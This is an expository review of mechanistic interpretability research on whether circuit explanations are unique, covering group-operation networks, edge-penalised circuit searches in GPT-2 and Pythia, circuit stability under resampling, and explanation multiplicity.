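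Stander and colleagues accepted much of the earlier data but explained it differently. They also saw weights concentrate on particular irreps, but showed that this follows from the cosets, because a list of numbers that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain irreps. A network that counts how many cosets two permutations share will also produce scores that correlate with the traces. The researchers found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

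They also made observations that the matrix account does not predict, such as neurons being constant on cosets. Neurons that track the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation is about zero for neurons that merely track related subgroups, even though these neurons often belong to the same irrep. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets each neuron respond to negative sums as well, lowered the loss further.

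This last result came from a series of interventions meant to test the coset account causally. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the series on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the networks cannot be using cosets. The results, averaged over 128 runs for each group, were nevertheless much the same:

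| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in both groups. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in their account of the network the t/2 terms sum to zero, so switching to the absolute value doubles the useful signal. Stander and colleagues' interventions had the effects their own account predicts, but they were weak evidence for it because a network with a different algorithm responds to them in the same way.

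### How far the third account reconciles them

Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the standard irrep they found five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item. The matrix of a permutation moves these vectors in the same way that the permutation moves the items. They call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, together with a vector a that is the same for all neurons of the circuit. Up to scale, its three lists of numbers are

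l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′.

The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors, and their contributions add up to

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[ aᵀ(b − b′) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the element that changes nothing, and its matrix is the identity. The product bᵀb′ is then largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but for those pairs the ReLU factor is zero. So the largest products are never subtracted from the right answer, whereas a wrong answer lines up different vectors and loses points for it.

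This account includes both earlier observations. The number bᵀρ(x)a depends only on where the permutation sends one vector, so it takes at most five values, one per coset, like the numbers in the table above. It is also built from a single irrep. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of numbers has this form exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from one irrep. Neither property implies the other, so each team had described a real feature of the neurons but not how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step, which does the combining, as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not said which numbers should cancel, how the output weights should be set or what the bias does, and the network's accuracy depends on all of these.

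The new account also explains why networks learn the standard irrep of S₅ much more often than another irrep with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set of the standard irrep has five vectors and so needs 25 neurons, while that of the other irrep has ten vectors and needs 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs of accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, computes the margin by which its correct answers outscore the wrong ones, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Where that margin exceeds the bound, the real network must also be correct. A good account makes this method faster than running the real network on every input.

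They trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. They inspected the networks and found 45 in which the account does not hold, either because the vector a varies between neurons or because some pairs of vectors are missing. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 have both properties that the earlier papers reported.

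The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. But a tight guarantee is strong confirmation, which interventions such as causal scrubbing cannot provide.

The dispute therefore ended differently from the XOR experiments. The two accounts looked incompatible because each was presented as the whole algorithm. Both were correct as descriptions of single neurons, and closer inspection of the weights showed what they had in common. Méloux and colleagues' readings of P and Q can be combined in this way only if we stop requiring every neuron to be a yes-or-no gate.

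Even a complete account of the method would not determine the details of a particular network. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their random seed, and the networks learned different irreps and different numbers of them. They conclude that networks draw their circuits from a shared family ("weak universality") but do not all learn the same ones, as "strong universality" would require. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since given a theoretical account of why irreps emerge in training for any finite group, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the question of which irreps a given run will learn as an open problem.

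### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response to these results is that explanations do not need to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic view, on which explanations are useful models and a good one lets people predict and control a system. It rejects the view that there is one true algorithm to discover. Different explanations of the same network can then both be acceptable, just as a road map and a metro map of the same city can.

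The pragmatic view works well for explanations that agree about everything one might want to do, but it does not make all of Méloux and colleagues' explanations acceptable. "The output is the same as S" and "the output is not R" predict the same answers on ordinary inputs, but editing R will change the output only if the second explanation is right. A standard of prediction and control would therefore eliminate some of the rivals, provided that researchers test both. It also matters who relies on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from Méloux and colleagues' result and studies the problems this causes when someone files an explanation as evidence. The competing circuits in that study were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice between them had consequences.

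Some multiplicity of interpretations may also be unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* ties every interpretation to a fixed level of detail, so one circuit has several interpretations at different levels. The paper argues that without this restriction, any two networks with the same outputs would count as having the same interpretation, and comparing interpretations would be pointless. This is a good reason to accept both a coarse and a fine description of one network, but it does not address two readings at the same level that give P and Q opposite roles.

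Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Sparsity rules out many candidates, but it left many in the XOR network, where the circuit with 24 readings was among the twelve sparsest of 59. The shortest formula could then be preferred, but two of the four that fit are equally short apart from a negation, and each can be placed in two ways. A preference for simplicity also requires a separate argument that training favours simple mechanisms. The evidence for this from the group networks is mixed. They tend to learn irreps that require few neurons, but Chughtai and colleagues found that they often learn more irreps than necessary.

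The most serious objection is that results from tiny networks may not hold for larger ones. XOR has only four inputs, so it rules out very few explanations. The number of rival explanations fell in networks trained on several tasks, which suggests that richer behaviour would rule out more. But larger networks also contain far more candidates, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments the number of rival explanations rose enormously with network size. Which effect is stronger in a language model is an empirical question that exhaustive enumeration cannot answer for a whole model.

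*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of a small, chosen group of neurons in pretrained language models from three families, which answered questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The toy results therefore carry over to language models. Makou and colleagues conclude the same from different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. How common the alternatives are probably depends on the question the model is asked.

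## Searches for different circuits behind one behaviour

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs for the exhaustive count that Méloux and colleagues made for XOR. But finding a second circuit is enough to show that the first is not the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, look for one with a search that penalises the edges of circuits it has already found. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied AND and OR gates.)

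They want to test what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that each function of a model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. Like Méloux and colleagues, they find this assumption in the wording of earlier papers. They also find it in two ways of grading search methods, by overlap with a known circuit and by performance with as few edges as possible. The criticism better fits grading by overlap, which penalises a method for finding a different but equally good circuit. A benchmark that rewards small faithful circuits can give both circuits the same score.

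### A penalty for reusing edges

The search extends DiscoGP, the mask-training method of Yu and colleagues. It masks only edges, keeps the model's weights fixed and sets every excluded edge to zero. Each edge e has a trainable number lₑ, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. At every training step, the search adds random noise and rounds the result, so that the edge is either in the circuit or out of it. Training minimises

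L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_o · L_overlap,

where each λ sets the weight of a term.

| Term | Formula | Lowest when |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −Σ log p(ŷ), with p from the circuit | The circuit is sure of the full model's answer ŷ |
| Completeness | −Σ (1/K) Σₖ log p̃(yₖ), with p̃ from the complement | The complement gives all K possible answers the same probability |
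| Sparsity | (1/\|E\|) · Σ σ(lₑ) over all edges E | The circuit has few edges |
| Overlap | (1/\|E\|) · Σ σ(lₑ) over the edges R of earlier circuits | The circuit has few edges in R |

The overlap term adds a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. A new edge has a penalty of λ_s and a reused edge has a penalty of λ_s + λ_o, so the search can still reuse an edge if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty. The completeness term trains the complement to favour neither answer, so a complement score near 50% on a choice between two names is partly a result of the training and not an independent finding about the circuit.

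### Two circuits, then twenty

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Chen and colleagues found one circuit of 1,158 edges (A) and another of 1,289 (B). Each ranks the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, while their complements score 46.2% and 45.8%. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges found in either, and most of the shared edges are in the early layers.

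Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. The real circuits share twice as many, which is still very few. They overlap more in their nodes, sharing 64% of those found in either circuit, but each circuit uses about 70% of all nodes, so chance alone would give about 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

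Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the overlap penalty, 20 runs from different random seeds shared 20 of 6,560 edges. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The same numbers can support nearly the opposite conclusion. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, twice as many as the real circuits do. The 11 shared edges also remained despite a penalty designed to remove them, and they score over 90% on their own. An overlap percentage counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even if the shared edges account for most of the performance. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that one can interpret the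 shared edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

### Other tasks and other search methods

The results were similar on other tasks. The table compares pairs of circuits found with the penalty to pairs that differ only in their random seed.

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap with penalty | Overlap, seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a drink to" (Mary) | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
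| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing" (herself) | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number agreement | "Ruth wasn't discussing" (herself) | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Noun agreement | "This woman sees these" (eyes) | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Python documentation | The next parameter of a function | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

The evidence from a second model, Pythia-160M, is weaker. Its 20 IOI circuits had 39 edges in common out of 11,470, but they averaged only 80% accuracy.

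Older methods also return different circuits after changes that should not matter. ACDC tests the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied the order, the IOI circuits shared 174 of 608 edges when removed edges were given values from corrupted inputs, and 302 of 6,951 when they were set to zero. EAP gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences, although its circuits did the task rather poorly.

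With Edge Pruning, the overlap depended strongly on the loss. Chen and colleagues compared the original loss, the KL divergence from the model's whole output distribution, with one that depends only on the answer to the task.

| Task | Target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Answer | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | Whole distribution | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |
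| Python documentation | Answer | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | Whole distribution | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The larger size of the circuits in the second and fourth rows doesn't explain their greater overlap, because two random sets of 499 edges on IOI would overlap by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution makes the search keep edges that the task doesn't need, which makes the method look more stable than it is. But the answer alone could equally be too weak a constraint. A choice between two names tests one comparison per sentence, while the whole distribution tests the scores of about 50,000 tokens, and far fewer subgraphs can reproduce all of those.

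*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses the whole distribution as its target for a similar reason. Its method retrains a small add-on to the model while removing edges, and a loss based on the right answer would let the add-on relearn the task through any remaining path. The paper also cautions that matching outputs does not constrain what happens inside the model. Even with the stricter target, the least similar IOI circuits shared only about a third of their edges, so a weak target explains at most part of the variety.

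### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared edges, tried smaller and smaller subsets, and found a chain of three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP (MLP 0), from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain produces the right name 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7 is an odd fit for this role, because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues examined the same route through the head's weights. They found that for 84.7% of the vocabulary, if the head attends to a word as MLP 0 represents it, that word is among the ten whose scores fall most.

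This suggests how the chain works, although neither paper gives this explanation. The circuit excludes everything that enters the head's queries and keys, so the head has no information about which word to attend to and presumably spreads its attention evenly. It then lowers the score of every word in the sentence once per occurrence. If each occurrence lowers the score by one point, "Mary" loses one and "John" loses two, so "Mary" scores higher. The method would fail when the head suppresses one name much more strongly than the other, which may account for the remaining 13.3%. If the output could be any word in the vocabulary, it would probably not be "Mary", because the circuit has lowered the scores of both names.

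In the intact model, the head's queries and keys work normally, and it attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. If this explanation is correct, the model's weights can perform the three-edge circuit's computation, but the intact model does not use it to find the indirect object.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise complete model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
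|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the edges form a chain, so cutting any one of them blocks the signal along the whole chain. The first two rows therefore show that the intact model can perform the task without the chain. The third row is harder to explain. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output has been cut, cutting the head's input from MLP 0 can affect the answer only through the few components that come after the head, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. They do not explain this drop, and it would be worth replicating. They call 31% close to chance, but a model that picks the wrong name 69% of the time still distinguishes between the two names.

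In another test, Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges of the chain from the search and could not find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without the chain only when they split IOI into its two sentence types and searched on each separately. They take this to mean that the chain seems essential only because researchers treat IOI as one task.

Splitting the task also makes it easier. The answer is always the second name in sentences such as "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", and always the first name in the other type. A circuit trained on one type can get every answer right by copying the name in that position, without detecting a repetition. The 2024 experiments of Yu and colleagues allowed the same shortcut because they used only sentences of the first type. One could rule it out by testing each circuit on the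 type it was not trained on.

### Many sums with nearly the same total

Chen and colleagues explain the variety of circuits with a counting argument. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. With enough edges to choose from, many different selections have nearly the same sum.

For example, let six edges add 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 to the lead of the right name. There are 20 ways to choose three of them. The sums are all multiples of 0.1 between 1.4 and 2.7, which allows only 14 values, so at least two of the selections must have the same sum. Some selections with similar sums also have no edge in common:

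1.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0

The general argument uses D numbers instead of one, e.g. the scores of m possible answers on each of N prompts, so that D = N · m. If no edge changes any of these numbers by more than B, the sums for circuits of s edges all lie between −sB and sB. Chen and colleagues divide the space of possible sums into boxes with sides of length δ. There are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ boxes, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must share a box, and their effects differ by at most δ on every number. If there are enough circuits per box, some box must contain two circuits with little overlap, because only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one.

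The argument has three assumptions. The edges' contributions must be additive, with no normalisation and only a small error. The full model's top answer must lead by at least some margin γ on every prompt. The circuit's scores must differ from the full model's by less than γ/2, so that the top answer loses less than γ/2, each rival gains less than γ/2, and no rival can overtake it.

The theorem depends mostly on Chen and colleagues' last assumption, that the circuits are close to the full model. Counting alone shows that two circuits in the same box resemble each other, but both could be equally poor matches for the model. In the example, the two selections have sums of 2.1 and 2.0, while all six edges together add 4.1. The theorem therefore establishes that a model has several faithful circuits only if that assumption holds.

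The first assumption is doubtful for circuits this small, because isolating them removes about 96% of the edges and a linear approximation is most plausible for small changes. The three-edge chain clearly violates additivity, since each edge is useless without the other two.

The counting argument helps explain the Edge Pruning results. With circuits of 1,200 edges out of 32,490, and δ equal to B, the largest effect of a single edge, there are about 10²²²⁸ circuits and 2,401ᴰ boxes, so counting guarantees a match for up to about 650 numbers. These could be one logit difference on each of 650 prompts, but not the 50,000 scores in the output for a single prompt. Similar circuits may exist without this guarantee, but matching many more numbers is a much stricter requirement.

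### Why removing one circuit also disables the other

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backup heads, which take over after damage. They hold that the different circuits are all active in the normal model and that each supports the task independently. The scores of the complements are hard to reconcile with that independence. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%) in place. If B supported the task independently, the model without A should still do well, but it scores 46.2%.

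One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges matter more than the rest. Both circuits probably contain at least part of the three-edge chain, since the search failed without it. Removing two of the chain's edges lowers the full model to 31%.

Another possibility is that B works only when the rest of the model is set to zero, as it is in B's own test. In the complement of A, the remaining edges of B run alongside some 30,000 others, which may push the output towards the wrong name. This can happen even if the circuits share nothing. For example, in a model with three parts, a and b might each add 2 to the lead of the right name while r subtracts 3. The right name would then lead by 2 with b alone, but trail by 1 with b and r together.

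| Parts kept | Lead of the right name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and r (the full model) | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Right |
| a alone | 2 | Right |
| b alone | 2 | Right |
| b and r (the complement of a) | 2 − 3 = −1 | Wrong |
| a and r (the complement of b) | 2 − 3 = −1 | Wrong |

Here a and b are two separate circuits. By the usual tests, each is faithful because it is sufficient by itself, complete because the model fails when it is removed, and as small as possible. But the full model needs both to overcome r, so they are two halves of one mechanism rather than alternatives. Wang and colleagues' original version of completeness would reveal this, because removing K = {a} reduces the lead to 0 in circuit a but to −1 in the model.

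The completeness term makes such cases more likely because it rewards adding any edge whose removal disrupts the rest of the model, whether or not that edge helps with the task. A complement that scores near 50% therefore does not show that the circuit contains everything that could produce the answer.

### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

Zero ablation may create circuits as well as reveal them. If r in the example were a negative name mover, setting it to zero would let a part succeed that is too weak to do so in the intact model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that, with either zero or mean ablation, a pruned circuit may reflect how the model compensates rather than how it usually works. The forum post *weak sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence for a similar problem with pruned circuits in models trained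 to have few nonzero weights.

Yu and colleagues claim that other replacement values keep traces of the original input. As evidence, they swapped the key words of an IOI sentence and found that the values on the model's edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. But a high similarity doesn't show that information about the names remains, because most of each vector may encode things that the two sentences have in common. The choice of ablation also can't fully explain why the methods find different circuits, since Edge Pruning and ACDC returned different circuits with corrupted values too.

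Choosing among many parts can produce a working circuit even in an untrained network. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) extends a line of proofs that a large random network contains subnetworks that closely approximate any sufficiently smaller network. The main tool in these proofs is also a subset-sum argument. The proofs do not apply directly to a search that selects whole edges in GPT-2, but they show that a subnetwork's ability to do a task is not in itself evidence that the network learned to do the task that way.

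The randomised-network test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would involve repeating the search on copies of GPT-2 with scrambled weights. If those copies also yielded accurate circuits with little overlap, the variety would come from the search. One could also corrupt only the edges unique to A in an otherwise normal run, then only those unique to B, and compare the damage from each with the damage from random sets of the same size. Chen and colleagues report neither test. Their experiments are good evidence that the usual criteria don't pick out a single set of edges in GPT-2 small, but they don't establish that the intact model has several independent ways of finding the indirect object. Makou and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Chen's, argue that circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation.

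## Repeated discovery with varied data and settings

Several teams have run ordinary circuit searches many times, without Chen and colleagues' penalty on reused edges, to measure how much the circuits vary with the sample of sentences and the technical settings.

### Resampling the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. An edge's importance for a task is its average effect over all the inputs that belong to the task,

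μₑ = E[ S(e, x, x′) ],

where S(e, x, x′) is the change in the output when edge e takes its value from a corrupted input x′ while the model runs on x. In practice, a researcher averages S over a sample, usually with an approximation such as EAP-IG, and keeps the edges that score highest.

An edge's effect varies a great deal from one sentence to the next. When Méloux and colleagues ablated each edge of GPT-2 small separately on IOI and greater-than sentences, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 sentences is uncertain by about 10%. That hardly matters for an edge far above the cutoff, but an edge within 10% of the cutoff may be included in the circuit for one sample and excluded for another.

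They then resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each resample. In a separate experiment, they used newly generated datasets. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits and, in brackets, the share of sentences on which the circuits' answers differed from the model's.

| Task | Model | Resampled data | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) |
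| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) |

Across all models and tasks, the overlap averaged 0.56 with resampled data, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But a new sample should change a circuit about as much as a resample of the same size does, so the gap suggests the experiments differed in some other way. On IOI in Llama, for example, the error rates of 66% and 15% show that the two experiments compared circuits of very different quality. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small is weak evidence of robustness, since that circuit apparently consists of a single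 edge.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, seven configurations of the EAP family produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Six of these circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%, yet two of those six had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit of the set. In GPT-2 small, 330 greater-than circuits found with varied data and settings together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge, from MLP 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but the tenth most common appeared in only 62%.

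Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability because larger samples or better approximations might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also allow that a circuit could have a stable core and an unstable periphery.

Some of the instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a search over mixed templates combines several circuits. CEAP, the paper's variant of EAP-IG, found more similar circuits than EAP-IG did across samples of 1,000 sentences, with comparable faithfulness. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuit overlaps above 0.95 across 40 random seeds.

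A result can also stay stable when some of the circuit's edges change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in the language model Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the examples changed, the circuits for reducing sycophancy had an overlap of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector is an average over many features, so replacing some edges barely changes it.

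### Circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also do different things. They used a copying task in which the model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and should predict the target next. The rule is the same for every choice of words, so the task can't explain any difference between circuits for rare and common words.

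Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' public training data and grouped tokens into four frequency bands. Within a band, the most common token is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. All words were in lower case, and word lengths had the same distribution in every band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new words and sentences each time, which gave 75 circuits. Removing a circuit from its model reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

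| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, a statistically reliable difference in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for the rarest words are also bigger than those for the most common ones. Circuits for rarer words work well on common words (92.1% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B), but circuits for common words work less well on rarer ones (71.7%). Taken alone, these results could suggest that the model handles rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

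### Whether the different edges do different things

To check this, Makou and colleagues sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. The edges found in all five form a "universal core". They added the edges found in only one condition to this core and measured how much accuracy rose, both on that condition and on the other four. The ratio of the two gains,

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition),

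would be close to 0 if the edges helped only with their own band and 1 if they helped equally everywhere.

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point. The ratio was lowest in Pythia-70M, at 81%. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. They were also unreliable, since around nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three runs.

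The universal core alone recovers 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core, containing every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters, so nearly all of the circuits' performance comes from edges that most conditions share.

The edges still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation because the advantage disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation damages the three largest models so much that the added edges gain less than half a point on any band, leaving almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was larger, between 4.8 and 6.9 points, though not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible.

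They also swapped activations between prompts. When they replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, models above 70 million parameters gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, they report this for the layer where swapping worked best, which is the last layer in three of the five models. The stream probably already contains the answer by then, so the test shows that the bands share a format for answers but gives little evidence about how the model finds them.

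Good transfer shows that a circuit works for more than one band, but the model could still have two separate mechanisms that can each copy any word. The universal core is better evidence for a single mechanism, because the previous token heads and induction heads that normally copy repeated sequences are both over-represented in it. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as induction heads should.

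A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% for three bands matched by word length, and the looser core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A circuit's advantage on its own band was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task, so the size difference seen in copying is not a general effect of word frequency.

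Most of this evidence comes from ACDC. EAP-IG's circuits had rather different edges, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's, and they also did not consistently do better on their own bands. But at the same size as ACDC's, EAP-IG's circuits for models above 70 million parameters were right at most 15% of the time, and they needed two to five times as many edges to keep half of the model's accuracy.

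### A test with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the context and recall the answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

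Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not memory, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. This check didn't use circuit discovery, so it showed independently that the rules relied on different components. Makou and colleagues then ran their usual procedure on the six models.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
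|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Result on the other circuit's data | 99.9% of original accuracy | 57.7% accuracy |

Each test offered the two rules' answers as alternatives, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. This is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms within the attention heads of a pretrained model could be much harder to tell apart.

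### Keeping all of a node's outgoing edges

The universal core of Pythia-1.4B gets about 12% of answers right if the test keeps only the core's edges, but about 97% if it also keeps every other edge that leaves the same nodes. Makou and colleagues call the first test edge-level evaluation and the second source-level evaluation. The difference between them was 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 22 in Pythia-70M.

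It is so large because every node has many outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, a head in the first layer can send its output to 16 heads and one MLP in each of the 23 later layers, and to the final output, for a total of 23 × 17 + 1 = 392 edges. If the search selects one of these edges, an edge-level test keeps only that edge and corrupts the other 391, whereas a source-level test keeps all 392. Under a source-level test, a circuit with a few hundred edges spread over many nodes can therefore include a large part of the model.

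Source-level evaluation also gives the same score to two circuits with the same source nodes but entirely different edges, because it runs the same subgraph for both. It is still a reasonable test of whether certain heads and MLPs are enough for a task. If the claim is about particular connections, as it is for any circuit from ACDC, the source-level score is only an upper bound, and Makou and colleagues recommend reporting it as one. They also recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

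### A grid of 15,840 settings

Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept nearly all the settings fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale instead varied the settings on one task, IOI in GPT-2 small. The motive is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system. A circuit is an obvious candidate for such evidence. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts who used the same model and tool, but different defensible settings, would file compatible statements.

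The plan, which Mahale fixed before the main experiment, combined search objectives, ablations, corrupted inputs, metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 overrepresent the metric "comprehensiveness", because nearly every combination that used it produced a circuit, compared with 22% to 37% for the other three metrics.

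A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n_c circuits out of N lead to statement c, the share of pairs with conflicting statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement should count as evidence only if a large majority of the defensible settings support it, at least 80%, and no statement came close to that threshold.

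Much of the conflict comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and is part of the statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and only the layers named, 27.1% of pairs still conflicted. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more all led to the same statement, so all the remaining conflicts came from smaller ones. With size fixed, random circuits conflicted more often than discovered ones, so the searches find something specific to the model.

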